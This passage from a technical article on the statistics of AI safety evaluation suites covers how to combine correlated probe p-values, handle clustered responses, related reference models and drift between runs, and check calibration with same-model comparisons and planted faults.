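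In the study, sending the same items to the same model again changed a median of 2.8% of the scores on Do-Not-Answer, where a classifier judges the responses. On TruthfulQA, where the score depends on whether a measure of text similarity crosses a threshold, 25% changed. These figures measure only the noise on single benchmarks. To find the correlation between two probes' errors, an evaluator has to correlate their score differences prompt by prompt on the prompts they share.

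Benchmarks with similar names aren't always redundant, even across models. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Model rankings often correlated only weakly between safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. Sometimes benchmarks with the same scoring format or task structure correlated more strongly than benchmarks for the same concept. One score from BBQ, a social bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. An evaluator who uses the typical-model null should therefore estimate correlations between probes from the reference models' results rather than guess them from the probes' names.

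### A shared reference set

Conformal p-values show how much damage a tiny correlation can do. Suppose an evaluator has one deception classifier, 100 transcripts known to be honest and 300 transcripts from a new model. The evaluator computes a conformal p-value for each new transcript by ranking its classifier score among those of the 100 honest ones, then combines the 300 p-values with Fisher's method.

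If the honest transcripts happen to have unusually low deception scores, all 300 p-values will be too small together. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* gives the exact size of this effect. With n reference points, any two of the p-values have a correlation of 1/(n + 2), which is less than 0.01 here, and the same is true of their logarithms. But 300 p-values form 89,700 ordered pairs, and together these make the variance of Fisher's sum about four times as large as it would be under independence. In general, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + γ, where γ is the number of test points divided by the number of reference points. The false-alarm rate at a nominal 5% approaches

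P(Z > 1.645 / √(1 + γ)),

where Z is a standard normal variable. For γ = 3, that is 20.5%.

This is an average over possible reference sets, and an evaluator usually has only one. In the same example, the worst 10% of reference sets give false-alarm rates above about 72%. Repeating the test on new transcripts doesn't reveal the problem, because the same bad reference set distorts every repetition.

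The corrected cutoff appears in *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023). For m test points it can be written as

2m + √(1 + γ) × (C − 2m),

where C is the ordinary chi-square cutoff. In the example, C is 658 and the null mean is 600, so the corrected cutoff is 600 + 2 × 58 = 716. Simply doubling C to 1,316 would be far too strict, because it would stretch the mean as well as the spread. The correction is valid in the limit of large samples, and only on average over reference sets.

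An evaluator who wants a guarantee for the specific reference set in use can enlarge each p-value instead. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* describes adjustments that make the p-values valid for a chosen share of reference sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 reference points, one of these adjustments raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046. The p-values are independent once the reference set is fixed, so the ordinary Fisher cutoff is safe, though the test loses some power.

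No such formula covers a suite with many scores for one model, where the correlation across models matters instead.

### Shuffling all the probes together

The best way to correct AF for correlated probes is the permutation test it already uses to compute its p-value. When the evaluator swaps the two models' labels on a prompt, every probe's score difference on that prompt changes sign. If the differences on two probes are a and b, their product is ab before the swap and (−a)(−b) = ab after it. The shuffled data therefore keep the correlation between the probes while removing any real difference between the models. If the labels were swapped at random separately for each probe, the products would change sign at random, which would remove the correlation and bring back the false alarms.

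If all 20 probes are copies of one probe, the 20 p-values within each row of the table of shuffles are equal, so every partial sum ranks the rows in the same order. The final p-value therefore equals the single probe's permutation p-value. The evaluator doesn't need to know that the probes are copies or estimate any correlation.

Liang and colleagues tested this kind of shuffling on correlated traits. Across 10,000 simulated samples per setting, most of AF's false-alarm rates at the 1% and 0.1% levels were within the range expected by chance, and the rest were very close. In a larger simulation with a million variants, the rates were correct down to the 0.001% level.

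Label-swapping isn't available when the null includes a tolerance, so an evaluator can instead estimate the correlations from the prompt-level differences, simulate thousands of sets of normal z-scores with those correlations, and use them as the rows of the table. The simulated scores should have mean zero, which puts every probe exactly at its tolerance. If the new model is better than the tolerance on some probes, their p-values tend to be larger and the partial sums smaller, so the test becomes more cautious. Unlike an exact permutation test, this approach depends on large samples.

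For the typical-model null, the rows can be the models themselves. With 134 reference models and one new one, the evaluator ranks each of the 135 against the others on every probe and computes its partial sums. The new model's final p-value comes from its position among the 135. This method preserves any correlation between probes across models, and the p-value is exact if the new model is exchangeable with the rest. The smallest possible p-value is again 1/135.

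### How far to trust Brown's approximation

In simulations by Yang and colleagues, a version of Brown's method for two-sided p-values took about 1% of the time of a permutation test with 1,000 shuffles. Both kept the false-alarm rate between 4.5% and 5% for normally distributed traits, but the Brown version's rate was slightly above 5% for traits with long-tailed distributions and a correlation of 0.75. *Zero and Tail Treatment Effect Heterogeneity Test for Semicontinuous Biomarkers* (2025) reports that Fisher's method raised too many false alarms for a pair of tests in simulated clinical trials, and that Brown's scaling restored the intended rate.

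Brown's method is less reliable at strict significance levels because it matches only the mean and variance of Fisher's sum, while very small p-values depend on the far tail. Zhang and Wu found it accurate at the 5% level, but at 0.1% it gave clearly too many false alarms. At the gene-scan threshold of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, its false-alarm rate was up to 200 times the stated rate. Their alternative also uses the skewness and the weight of the tails, and it stayed accurate at every level they tried. Brown's method is good enough for a release decision at 5%, but the alternative or shuffling is a better choice for a developer who tests every checkpoint at 0.1%.

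Errors in the estimated correlations also add up. For two-sided p-values, the covariance depends on the squared correlation, so a chance correlation of either sign looks like real dependence. Yang and colleagues estimate that each uncorrelated pair adds about 3.9/n to the variance, where n is the sample size, and they subtract this amount. Without this subtraction, a suite of 100 independent probes with 100 shared prompts would have nearly double the estimated variance and would seem to contain about 51 independent probes.

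More fundamentally, Brown's method applies only to Fisher's sum over all the probes. AF also needs the distribution of the sum over the k smallest p-values, and matching two moments of the full sum doesn't provide that. So Brown's method works well as a quick check on how redundant a suite is, but it can't replace the shuffles.

### The Cauchy combination test

Liu and Xie (2018), in *Cauchy combination test*, took a different approach and looked for a statistic that correlation barely affects. Their test converts each p-value to tan((0.5 − p)π), averages the results to get T, and reports

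p = 1/2 − arctan(T)/π.

Under the null, each converted value follows a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that one extreme value can dominate the average. The average of standard Cauchy variables is also standard Cauchy if the variables are independent or all equal, so the formula is exact for independent probes and for copies of the same probe. For other forms of dependence, Liu and Xie prove that the formula becomes accurate as the p-value gets smaller, provided that every pair of test statistics is jointly normal. Long, Li and colleagues (2021), in *The Cauchy Combination Test under Arbitrary Dependence Structures*, relax that condition and show that six common models of dependence meet the weaker one.

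The Cauchy test needs only the p-values, without shuffles or correlations. For the earlier suite with one p-value of 0.0001 among 100 probes, it gives about 0.01, like the minimum-p test. For the suite where all 100 p-values are 0.3, it gives 0.3, while Fisher's method gives 0.026. The Cauchy result is right if the 100 probes are copies of one another, but if they are independent, the test discards good evidence of a general decline.

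Theory suggests that this weakness is hard to avoid. According to *Validity and Power of Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests under Asymptotic Dependence* (Gui, Mao and colleagues, 2025), heavy-tailed combination tests gain power over the Bonferroni correction at very strict levels only if extreme p-values tend to occur together and the signal isn't extremely sparse. Normally distributed test statistics don't meet the first condition unless they are perfectly correlated. Even at a correlation of 0.9, one extreme score becomes a poor predictor of another as the threshold rises. The Cauchy test is best seen as a minimum-p test that doesn't apply an extra correction for duplicate probes.

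The Cauchy test's guarantee also holds only in the limit. In the simulations of *Aggregating Dependent Signals with Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests* (2023), the test stayed within a 5% false positive rate when the p-values were independent, but at a correlation of 0.5, it and all the similar tests slightly exceeded that rate. The paper still describes the control as approximately achieved.

P-values near 1 are a bigger practical problem for safety suites. A p-value of 0.9999 exactly cancels one of 0.0001, so a large improvement on one probe can hide a severe fault on another. A p-value of exactly 1, which a saturated probe often produces, converts to minus infinity and makes the combined p-value 1, whatever the other p-values are. Gui and colleagues recommend a truncated version that limits how negative a converted value can be. An evaluator who uses tolerances or one-sided tests should not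 use the untruncated version.

### Bounds that hold under any dependence

The Bonferroni correction keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the stated level however the probes are correlated, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities. But it counts 100 copies of the same probe as 100 separate chances of a false alarm, so it is stricter than necessary.

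Fisher's sum has a similar bound. Under any dependence, e (about 2.718) times the geometric mean of the p-values is a valid p-value. With 100 probes, this raises the 5% cutoff for Fisher's sum from 234 to 799. A suite in which every p-value is 0.02 would just miss the higher cutoff. Gui and colleagues likewise say that the corrections that make combination tests valid under arbitrary dependence are often very conservative.

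These bounds are useful when an evaluator has only the p-values, for example from a published report, and not the responses behind them. The Bonferroni correction is then the sensible choice for finding one severe fault. An evaluator who has the raw data has little reason to use bounds conservative enough to cover every possible correlation, because shuffling can reproduce the actual one.

### What calibration can't restore

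The weak general fault described earlier shifts all 100 probes by half a standard error. With independent probes, Fisher's method detects it more than 99% of the time. If the test errors have a correlation of 0.3, the best possible test for this fault uses the average z-score, whose standard deviation rises from 0.10 to 0.55. That test has only about 23% power at the 5% level, and adding more probes with the same correlation would hardly change this. Collecting more prompts would help because it makes the shift larger relative to the noise, but reaching 80% power would take about 7.6 times as many prompts.

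Yang and colleagues also found that when a variant affected all five traits equally, the power of the permuted Fisher test fell from 0.91 for uncorrelated traits to 0.52 at a correlation of 0.75. The uncorrected test appeared more powerful, at 0.69, but it raised two and a half times as many false alarms as it should have. Liang and colleagues found that AF lost power as correlation increased when the variant affected all 20 traits.

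Correlation between probes can help detection. If two probes nearly always rise and fall together by chance, a gap between them is strong evidence that something has affected only one. Fisher's method and AF ignore such gaps, but multivariate analysis of variance, a classical test that uses the full correlation matrix, takes them into account. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, this test had a power of 0.82 at a correlation of 0.75 when the variant affected the five traits by different amounts, compared with 0.58 for the permuted Fisher test. When the effects were equal, its power was only 0.20.

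An evaluator using AF could remove the correlation from the z-scores before computing p-values. Zhang and Wu warn that this often weakens the signal. The two results above show that it makes a fault easier to detect when the fault affects one of several similar probes, but harder when it affects them all. The second kind of fault seems more likely when the probes measure nearly the same behaviour, so the original scores are the safer default.

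Near-copies also affect which faults AF finds, even when its false-alarm rate is correct. If 40 of 100 probes are classifiers on neighbouring layers, a chance fluctuation in one of them appears in all 40. The shuffled rows contain the same shared fluctuations, so the longer sums must be much higher to count as unusual. This makes a moderate fault spread over the other 60 probes harder to detect. Averaging the 40 into one probe before the test, or using the redundancy weights described earlier, prevents one family from dominating the suite.

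## When samples are not independent

Correlation between probes distorts the combined result even if each p-value is correct, but dependence between samples makes the individual p-values wrong. If an evaluator collects ten responses to every prompt and treats them as independent observations, each probe's p-value will usually be too small, and correcting for correlation between probes cannot fix this. A permutation test that shuffles individual responses has the same problem because it also assumes they are independent.

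Responses to the same prompt tend to get similar scores because they share its topic, its difficulty and its effect on the model. Statisticians call the responses to one prompt a *cluster* and measure their similarity with the *intraclass correlation* ρ, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between clusters. If ρ is 0, the responses can be treated as independent, and if it is 1, all ten responses to a prompt get the same score, so the last nine add no information.

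### Ten responses per prompt

With m responses to each prompt and an intraclass correlation of ρ, the variance of the average score is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if all the responses were independent. This factor is the *design effect*. For ten responses per prompt and ρ = 0.3, it is 3.7, so the average of 1,000 responses to 100 prompts is about as precise as the average of 270 independent responses.

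An evaluator who ignores the clusters gets a standard error that is too small by a factor of √3.7, or 1.92. Under the null, the z-score then has a standard deviation of 1.92 instead of 1. A one-sided test at the 5% level, which rejects when z exceeds 1.645, therefore rejects about 20% of the time.

With 20 such probes that are otherwise independent, the minimum-p test at 5% rejects if any z-score exceeds 2.80. Each null probe exceeds that threshold 7.3% of the time, 28 times as often as it should, and the chance that at least one does is 78%. Fisher's method raises a false alarm in roughly 70% of cases. The minimum-p test was too cautious when the probes were copies of one another, but clustering sharply raises its false alarm rate, because z-scores that are too widely spread inflate the extreme tail most.

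These figures assume that the evaluator treats all responses as independent and that the two models answered separate sets of prompts.

Real intraclass correlations vary a lot. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found a median of 0.744, with a range of 0.59 to 0.95. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, reports a much lower value of 0.171. But the audit used the same 350 prompts for eight model variants under three conditions, which gave about 25 responses per prompt and a design effect of 5.15, so its 8,830 responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones.

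Collecting more responses to the same prompts soon adds little precision. With an intraclass correlation of 0.3, even unlimited responses to 100 prompts provide no more information than 333 independent responses. Zhou and colleagues calculate that unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval for the median model by only 14%. They recommend running each problem two or three times to estimate the intraclass correlation and using the rest of the budget for new problems.

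### The same prompts for both models

In a release test both models usually answer the same prompts. A prompt that tempts the old version into misbehaving will often tempt the new one too, and this shared part cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. Let r be the correlation, across prompts, between the two models' true misbehaviour rates. If both models have the same ρ and the same overall variance, the true variance of the difference, divided by the variance that a calculation for independent responses gives, is

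1 + (m − 1)ρ − mρr.

The table gives the result for ten responses per prompt and an intraclass correlation of 0.3.

| Correlation r between the models | Variance ratio | False alarms, one probe at 5% | False alarms, minimum-p over 20 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 | 20% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 13% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 7% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.7 | 2.5% | 0.8% |

Sharing prompts can therefore remove the problem or even make the naive test too conservative. *The Granularity Gap* warns that its confidence intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow. That factor is right for a single average but probably too large for comparisons between model generations that answered the same prompts. The paper's paired test by prompt still found an overwhelming difference between the generations.

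The last row describes two models that behave identically on every prompt. All 20 responses to a prompt are then interchangeable, so the evaluator could safely shuffle single responses within each prompt. But a new version may do better on some prompts and worse on others while its average stays the same. If r is 0.5, shuffling single responses within prompts then gives a false alarm about the average in about 16% of cases.

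Differences between prompts are a source of error when an evaluator wants to know how a model does on prompts of a given kind, but not when the evaluator only wants to know how it does on the exact prompts tested. Zhou and colleagues found that the usual interval, which pools all runs, was about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set. Safety evaluators nearly always care about prompts that users haven't sent yet, so the prompt should normally be the smallest unit in the analysis.

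### Shuffling whole units

The fix is to shuffle whole *exchangeable units*, the smallest blocks of data that are independent of one another and could have come from either model under the null. For a release comparison, the procedure has four steps.

1. Identify the unit. Two responses belong to the same unit if they share a prompt or anything else that could make their scores alike.
2. For each probe, average each model's scores within a unit and subtract, which leaves one difference per unit. Compute the probe's p-value from the average and spread of these differences.
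3. For each shuffle, toss a coin for every unit. On heads, swap the model labels on everything in the unit, which flips the sign of its difference on every probe at once.
4. Recompute every probe's p-value from the flipped differences, and use the results as one row of the table from which AF gets its final p-value.

The evaluator doesn't need to know ρ or r, because the spread of the differences reflects both. The test is exact if swapping the labels on a unit would leave the distribution of the data unchanged. If only the average difference is zero, the test is approximate, and the approximation is good when there are many units of similar size.

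Step 2 protects the test's power, since the shuffles alone keep the suite's false-alarm rate correct. If the p-values were computed as though responses were independent, the most heavily clustered probes would dominate the sums.

If the two models answered separate prompts, there are no pairs to flip. The evaluator can instead shuffle the model labels among whole prompts, provided that the prompts were randomly assigned to the models.

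Current guidance on model evaluations agrees on the main points. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) uses the term "pseudoreplication" for treating individual responses as independent participants. It recommends paired differences by item, with clustered standard errors if the items are grouped by passage or scenario. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites Miller's 2024 advice to calculate standard errors from the average score for each question. The Python library *evalci* (2026) can compute confidence intervals by resampling whole clusters. This guidance is not specific to AF, but AF needs the same units of analysis as any other test.

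### Clusters inside clusters

Prompts are often related too. Safety benchmark developers write many prompts from a few templates, and *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) points out that they often build adversarial prompts iteratively around one vulnerability.

A weak similarity at the level of the template can do more harm than a strong one at the level of the prompt. Suppose a probe has 20 templates, 25 prompts per template and ten responses per prompt. Templates account for 5% of the variance in scores, prompts within a template for 25%, and individual responses for the rest. The variance of the average is then

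0.05/20 + 0.25/500 + 0.70/5,000 = 0.00314,

in units of the variance of one score. The 5,000 responses are worth about 318 independent ones. The templates contribute four-fifths of this variance because there are only 20 of them. If the models answer separate prompts from separate templates, an evaluator who carefully clusters by prompt but ignores the templates still gets about 21% false alarms at the 5% level.

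The usual rule is therefore to flip signs at the highest level where the units are independent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of how narrow training can make a model misbehave broadly, counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the responses to them as one cluster. For one of its measurements, treating every row as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

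Clustering can change a study's conclusions. GSM-Symbolic, a test of mathematical reasoning, turned 100 school problems into templates, generated 50 variants from each, and reported that models consistently did worse on the variants than on the originals. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models. They let difficulty vary between templates, resampled whole templates, and found a significant change in only eight models. This weakens the claim of a consistent drop, although the other 12 models may have had drops too small to detect with 100 templates.

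Answers within a conversation also form a cluster. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), each conversation contained three answers, and clustering by conversation increased most of the standard errors for how far assistants mirrored a user's politics. Adaptive red-teaming is the extreme case, because each attack is based on the response to the last. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) counts an expert's whole campaign of a hundred such attacks as one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and nothing carried over.

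*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judge models score the same responses 50 times and found that 44.7% of the variance in scores came from the judges' own inconsistency. Averaging repeated ratings reduces this noise, but 50 ratings of one response still count as one observation of the model under test.

A judge may also score transcripts in batches, and its standards may shift from one batch to the next. Batches can cut across prompts, so flipping by prompt doesn't account for these shifts. The easiest solution is to put both models' responses to a prompt in the same batch, so that a harsh or lenient batch affects both equally. If that is impossible, the analysis has to account for clustering by both prompt and batch. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), which gave up to 2,700 invented biographies the same 116 survey questions, clustered its standard errors by question and by biography. The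 large effects remained significant, but several small effects of race and age did not.

### How few units are enough

Larger units are safer but leave fewer signs to flip. Ten units have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, sign combinations, so a one-sided p-value can't fall below 1/1,024. Running 10,000 random shuffles doesn't lower this minimum, because they only repeat the same 1,024 combinations. With four units the minimum is 1/16, so the test can never reject at the 5% level.

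This floor applies to the suite's final p-value if all the probes share the same ten units. It is low enough for a release decision at 5% or 1%. If each probe has its own ten independent units, the evaluator can flip each probe's units separately, and a suite of 100 probes has far more combinations than anyone could use. As before, the individual p-values should come from a formula, here a t-test on the ten differences, so that the floor doesn't limit them.

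Clustered standard errors have no such floor, but they tend to be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum, and says that nominal 5% tests have false-alarm rates of 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 models as the clusters.

Two studies from 2026 show how much the choice of unit can matter. In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) asked whether language models give less varied answers than people. They collected responses from 23 models to 390 prompts, 30 in each of 13 languages, and measured similarity on a scale where identical texts score 1. One model's answers to a prompt scored 0.200 higher on this scale than different people's answers. The second comparison in the table is between answers from different models and answers from different people.

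| Comparison | Gap | 95% interval, resampling prompts | 95% interval, resampling languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model against different people | 0.200 | 0.186 to 0.214 | 0.169 to 0.228 |
| Different models against different people | 0.093 | 0.078 to 0.108 | 0.055 to 0.126 |

Both intervals more than double in width when the unit is a whole language instead of a prompt. The 390 prompts are then equivalent to about 88 independent prompts for the first comparison and 70 for the second. An intraclass correlation of only 0.12 to 0.16 within languages would be enough to cause this. A smaller effect might not have held up, but the conclusion still holds here because all 13 languages showed the first gap, and flipping signs by language would give the smallest possible p-value, 1/8,192.

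Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, gave coding models 381 programming tasks from 21 software repositories, once with the original detailed description and once with a short, realistic request. To test effects averaged over several models, they took the majority outcome of three runs for each task and flipped the signs of all results from the same repository together. Twenty-one repositories allow about two million sign combinations, but some contributed many more tasks than others, so the tasks were about as spread out as if they had come from 14 repositories of equal size.

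One of their results was borderline. Telling the models why a user wanted a new feature raised success by 3.8 points. Resampling repositories gave a 95% interval of 0.2 to 8.2 points, which excludes zero, but the sign-flip test gave a p-value of 0.076. Both methods account for the clusters, so an evaluator should choose one in advance. For single models, Kim and colleagues used a test that treats tasks from the same repository as independent, so those p-values may be too small.

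### Clusters and fixed limits

Swapping labels requires two models. For a probe that tests one model against a fixed limit, the evaluator has to change the formula for the p-value instead. Suppose the limit is 1 misbehaving response in 1,000 and the model misbehaves in 4 of 1,000 responses. The binomial p-value is 0.019. If the responses came from 100 prompts, with an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the p-value rises to about 0.10 under a beta-binomial distribution, which lets the misbehaviour rate differ from prompt to prompt.

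Clustering also makes a clean result less reassuring. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour is 37% with independent responses but 65% in the clustered case, because the failures concentrate on a few prompts that the suite may not contain. Kaur makes the same point generally, and recommends a beta-binomial model over a binomial formula that uses the effective sample size.

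Published reports rarely give enough detail for this calculation. Kaur reports that Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 listed harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience. None of nine such documents from leading developers gave the intraclass correlation or an equivalent.

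### Related models

When the null hypothesis is that the new model is a typical safe model, the samples are the reference models. Many of these are not independent, because developers fine-tune one base model into several products and train small models on the outputs of large ones.

Suppose an evaluator has 134 safe reference models from ten families, and models in one family score almost identically. The reference set is then equivalent to about ten independent models. A safe model from an eleventh family has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring worse than all of them, which gives it a p-value of 1/135. A p-value that low should occur for 0.7% of safe models, but here it occurs for 9%. Ranking whole families instead would give valid p-values, but none could fall below 1/11. Reaching 5% would require at least 19 reference families.

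A new model from a family already in the set causes the opposite problem. If it inherited a fault from a shared ancestor, its siblings in the set have the same fault, so the new model looks typical.

The genetic version of AF doesn't solve this, because Liang and colleagues assume a sample of unrelated people and shuffle genotypes among them. Relatives share many genes besides the one under test, and those genes make their traits alike. Shuffling genotypes between families breaks up this pattern, so the shuffled data vary less than they should.

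Geneticists have three main remedies, which Won, Kim and colleagues (2015), in *Family-based association analysis*, describe in proposing a test for many traits and variants at once:

- **Known kinship.** A *mixed model* gives each person a random effect on each trait, and the family tree determines how strongly these effects correlate. For full siblings the genetic correlation is 0.5, and for strangers it is 0.
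- **Estimated relatedness.** If a sample mixes populations with different ancestry, a family tree isn't enough. Researchers then estimate how similar each pair of people is from variants across the whole genome.
- **Comparisons within families.** Chance decides which of a parent's two copies of a gene a child inherits. A test can therefore ask whether children with a disease inherited one version more often than chance predicts, and differences between populations don't affect the answer.

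Known kinship is less useful for AI models than it is in genetics. Developers sometimes publish which base model they started from, but no law of inheritance determines how much of it a fine-tuned model keeps. For example, a fine-tuned model might keep nearly all of the base model's knowledge of chemistry but lose its willingness to discuss the subject.

Estimated relatedness looks more promising, because an evaluator could measure how similarly two models answer thousands of questions unrelated to the safety probes. But Won and colleagues warn that the correction depends on an accurate estimate and fails if population structure differs across the genome. Models seem likely to have a similar problem, because two models might share a base but not their safety training, or the reverse, so their relatedness would differ between probes.

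AF could in principle use p-values from a mixed model, and Liang and colleagues list a mixed-model program among the tools that can supply them. For combining studies, they propose simulating the null distribution from correlated normal scores instead of shuffling. Nobody appears to have tried this with AI models, and a few dozen families may be too few to estimate the correlations well.

Within-family comparison carries over best from genetics, because testing a new version against its predecessor already compares a child with its parent. The similarity between the two versions helps, because more of the prompt effects cancel. But training has no equivalent of the random inheritance of genes, so the randomness behind the p-value has to come from sampling prompts and responses. The test therefore shows whether the new version differs from its predecessor, not whether either is typical.

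Choosing one model from each family reduces the problem but may not remove it. Davey and colleagues found that 245 of 253 pairs of models gave more similar answers than pairs of people did, including pairs from different developers. The eight exceptions all involved very small models that often produced gibberish. These results are a reason not to assume that separate families are independent, although similar wording doesn't prove that safety scores are correlated.

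### Drift between the runs

A developer may have tested the old model in March and the new one in September. Between those dates, the serving company's software or the judge may have changed. Either change can look like a difference between the models.

Drift is a bias, so larger samples make false alarms more likely. Suppose both models really misbehave in 5% of responses, but the updated judge flags 6% of the September transcripts. A one-sided test at the 5% level then raises a false alarm about 25% of the time with 1,000 independent responses per model, and 93% of the time with 10,000. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) likewise separates random variation between prompts and repetitions, which averages out, from the effects of choices such as the temperature and the scoring method, which don't.

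Shuffling whole units can't fix drift either. Every old response came from March and every new one from September, so swapping the labels mixes the effect of the date with the effect of the model. If the same judge scores the whole suite, the drift may also shift most probes slightly in one direction, which is the kind of dense signal AF detects well.

The evaluator should run both models again in the same period, in random order, with the same settings, scaffold and judge. If the run takes several days, the evaluator should test both models on the same prompts each day, so that a change in conditions affects both. When conditions vary from day to day in ways that might affect the models differently, the exchangeable unit is the day, and a ten-day run has only ten units.

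Drift is hard to rule out after the data are collected. Zhou and colleagues note that caching or changes in the serving system would break their assumption that repeated runs are independent. They couldn't check for drift because they sent their requests in batches and didn't know what order the providers processed them in. Davey and colleagues recorded the exact version of every model they ran themselves, but the commercial service they used to measure similarity gave no version number.

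If the old model is no longer available, the evaluator can have the current judge rescore the stored transcripts. That removes drift in the judge, but not changes in how the old model was served. Using a fixed limit on misbehaviour avoids the comparison with the old model.

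## Checking the test on models with known behaviour

Clustered prompts, drift between runs or a coding mistake can raise AF's false-alarm rate to several times the stated one, and the problem can't be seen from the final p-value. An evaluator can look for such problems by running the whole pipeline on models whose behaviour is known. The test should raise an alarm no more often than the significance level allows when a model is compared with itself, and about as often as the power calculations predict when it is compared with a version that has a planted fault.

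Nobody appears to have published either check for AF on AI probes. The genetics simulations don't replace them, because they involved no prompts, judges or servers. The closest evidence comes from studies that used plain Fisher combination or other tests to detect changed language models and watermarked text.

### Comparing a model with itself

For the first check, the evaluator uses one model as both the old version and the new one. They collect two sets of responses, score both, run the shuffles and record the final p-value, then repeat this many times and count the alarms. If 1,000 comparisons produce ten alarms, the observed rate is 1%, with a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000), or about 0.6 percentage points, so the true rate could be from about 0.4% to 1.6%. Halving that margin takes four times as many comparisons.

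*On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (He, Shang and colleagues, 2025) checks 1,000 human-written texts for watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that a developer builds into a model's text. It applies eight tests for three kinds of watermark, aiming for a false-alarm rate of 1%, and reports observed rates between 0.4% and 1.5%. Perfectly calibrated tests would produce roughly this spread by chance, so the results are reassuring but can't show which test is calibrated best.

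Running a safety suite 1,000 times takes far more compute than scoring 1,000 texts. With 100 probes and 1,660 responses per model on each probe, comparing two models once takes 332,000 responses. An evaluator may only be able to run ten comparisons, and if none of them raises an alarm, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%.

In a same-model comparison, the individual probes' z-scores should have a standard deviation of about 1. With 100 independent probes, a single comparison is enough to estimate this to within about 0.14. The standard deviation was 1.92 in the earlier example with ten responses per prompt, so one fresh comparison would reveal the error. The evaluator can also average the z-scores within each comparison. If those averages vary more between real comparisons than between shuffled rows, something is shifting all the probes in a run together.

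### Why fresh runs are better than splits

An approach that needs fewer responses is to collect one large set and split it at random into two halves, thousands of times. A permutation test passes this check by construction, because it uses the same random splitting to build its null distribution. An evaluator who wrongly shuffles single responses instead of whole prompts will see a 5% false-alarm rate on random splits of single responses, but could still get 20% in real use.

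Both halves also come from the same period and use the same servers and judge. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's responses in 2025. The bugs affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks. Random halves of a dataset from those weeks would contain about the same number of bad responses, but a fresh run from another month would not.

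Even small shifts can raise the false-alarm rate when every probe shares them. Suppose the judge's strictness varies between runs, and the difference shifts all 100 probes together by an amount with a standard deviation of half a standard error. Fisher's method still has a false-alarm rate of 5% on splits of one run. On fresh runs, the calculated rate is about 36% for Fisher's method and at least about 30% for AF.

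The same-model runs should follow the plan for the real comparison. If the evaluator will test both versions in the same week in random order, they should test the one model that way under two names. If they will reuse stored scores for the old version, the two runs should be months apart.

Stored responses are still useful for finding errors in formulas and code. In their study of next-token probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues generated 10,000 outputs per prompt from each of five open-weight models. They then ran 1,000 tests per model, each comparing two samples of ten outputs drawn from that same model. To make the noise realistic, they mixed their prompts with random user traffic, because other requests in the same batch slightly change the probabilities a model computes.

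Fresh runs also have a weakness, because a model compared with itself behaves identically on every prompt. The earlier table for shared prompts showed that an analysis that ignores clusters can look too cautious in that case and still raise too many false alarms when comparing two real versions. A same-model check would therefore pass a faulty analysis. Randomly assigning separate prompts to the two sides exposes the error.

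Another remedy is to include changes that should be harmless. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models change their medical advice when someone edits a patient's gender or writing style. They tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 14, the edit changed the answers more than rerunning the unedited prompt did. But 12 of those 14 effects were no longer significant when compared with the effect of paraphrasing a similar share of the text. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some paraphrases may have altered the meaning, which would make this comparison too strict.

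For a release test, the equivalent is a set of versions that the developer fine-tuned on harmless data. These versions do differ from the original, so an alarm on one of them isn't strictly a false alarm. But if most of them trigger the test and a closer look finds nothing wrong, the tolerances are too narrow.

### Planting a fault

The evaluator should vary how many probes a planted fault affects and how often it appears. The easiest way to plant one is to replace some of the reference model's responses with responses from a model that misbehaves. Suppose the reference model misbehaves on 1% of a probe's prompts and the faulty model on 50%. Replacing the responses to 4% of the prompts raises the rate to about 3%. With 1,560 prompts per model, that gives an average z of 4, and AF should detect the fault at least 65% of the time when it affects only one probe out of 100. The evaluator can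 then plant the same fault in 5, 10 or all 100 probes, and vary the percentage of responses replaced.

With a hundred repetitions, the evaluator can measure a power of 65% to within about nine points. If the measured power is 30%, something in the pipeline is weakening the signal. The evaluator should replace all the responses to a prompt together, because real faults may be confined to certain prompts. Scattering single bad responses would spread the fault too evenly.

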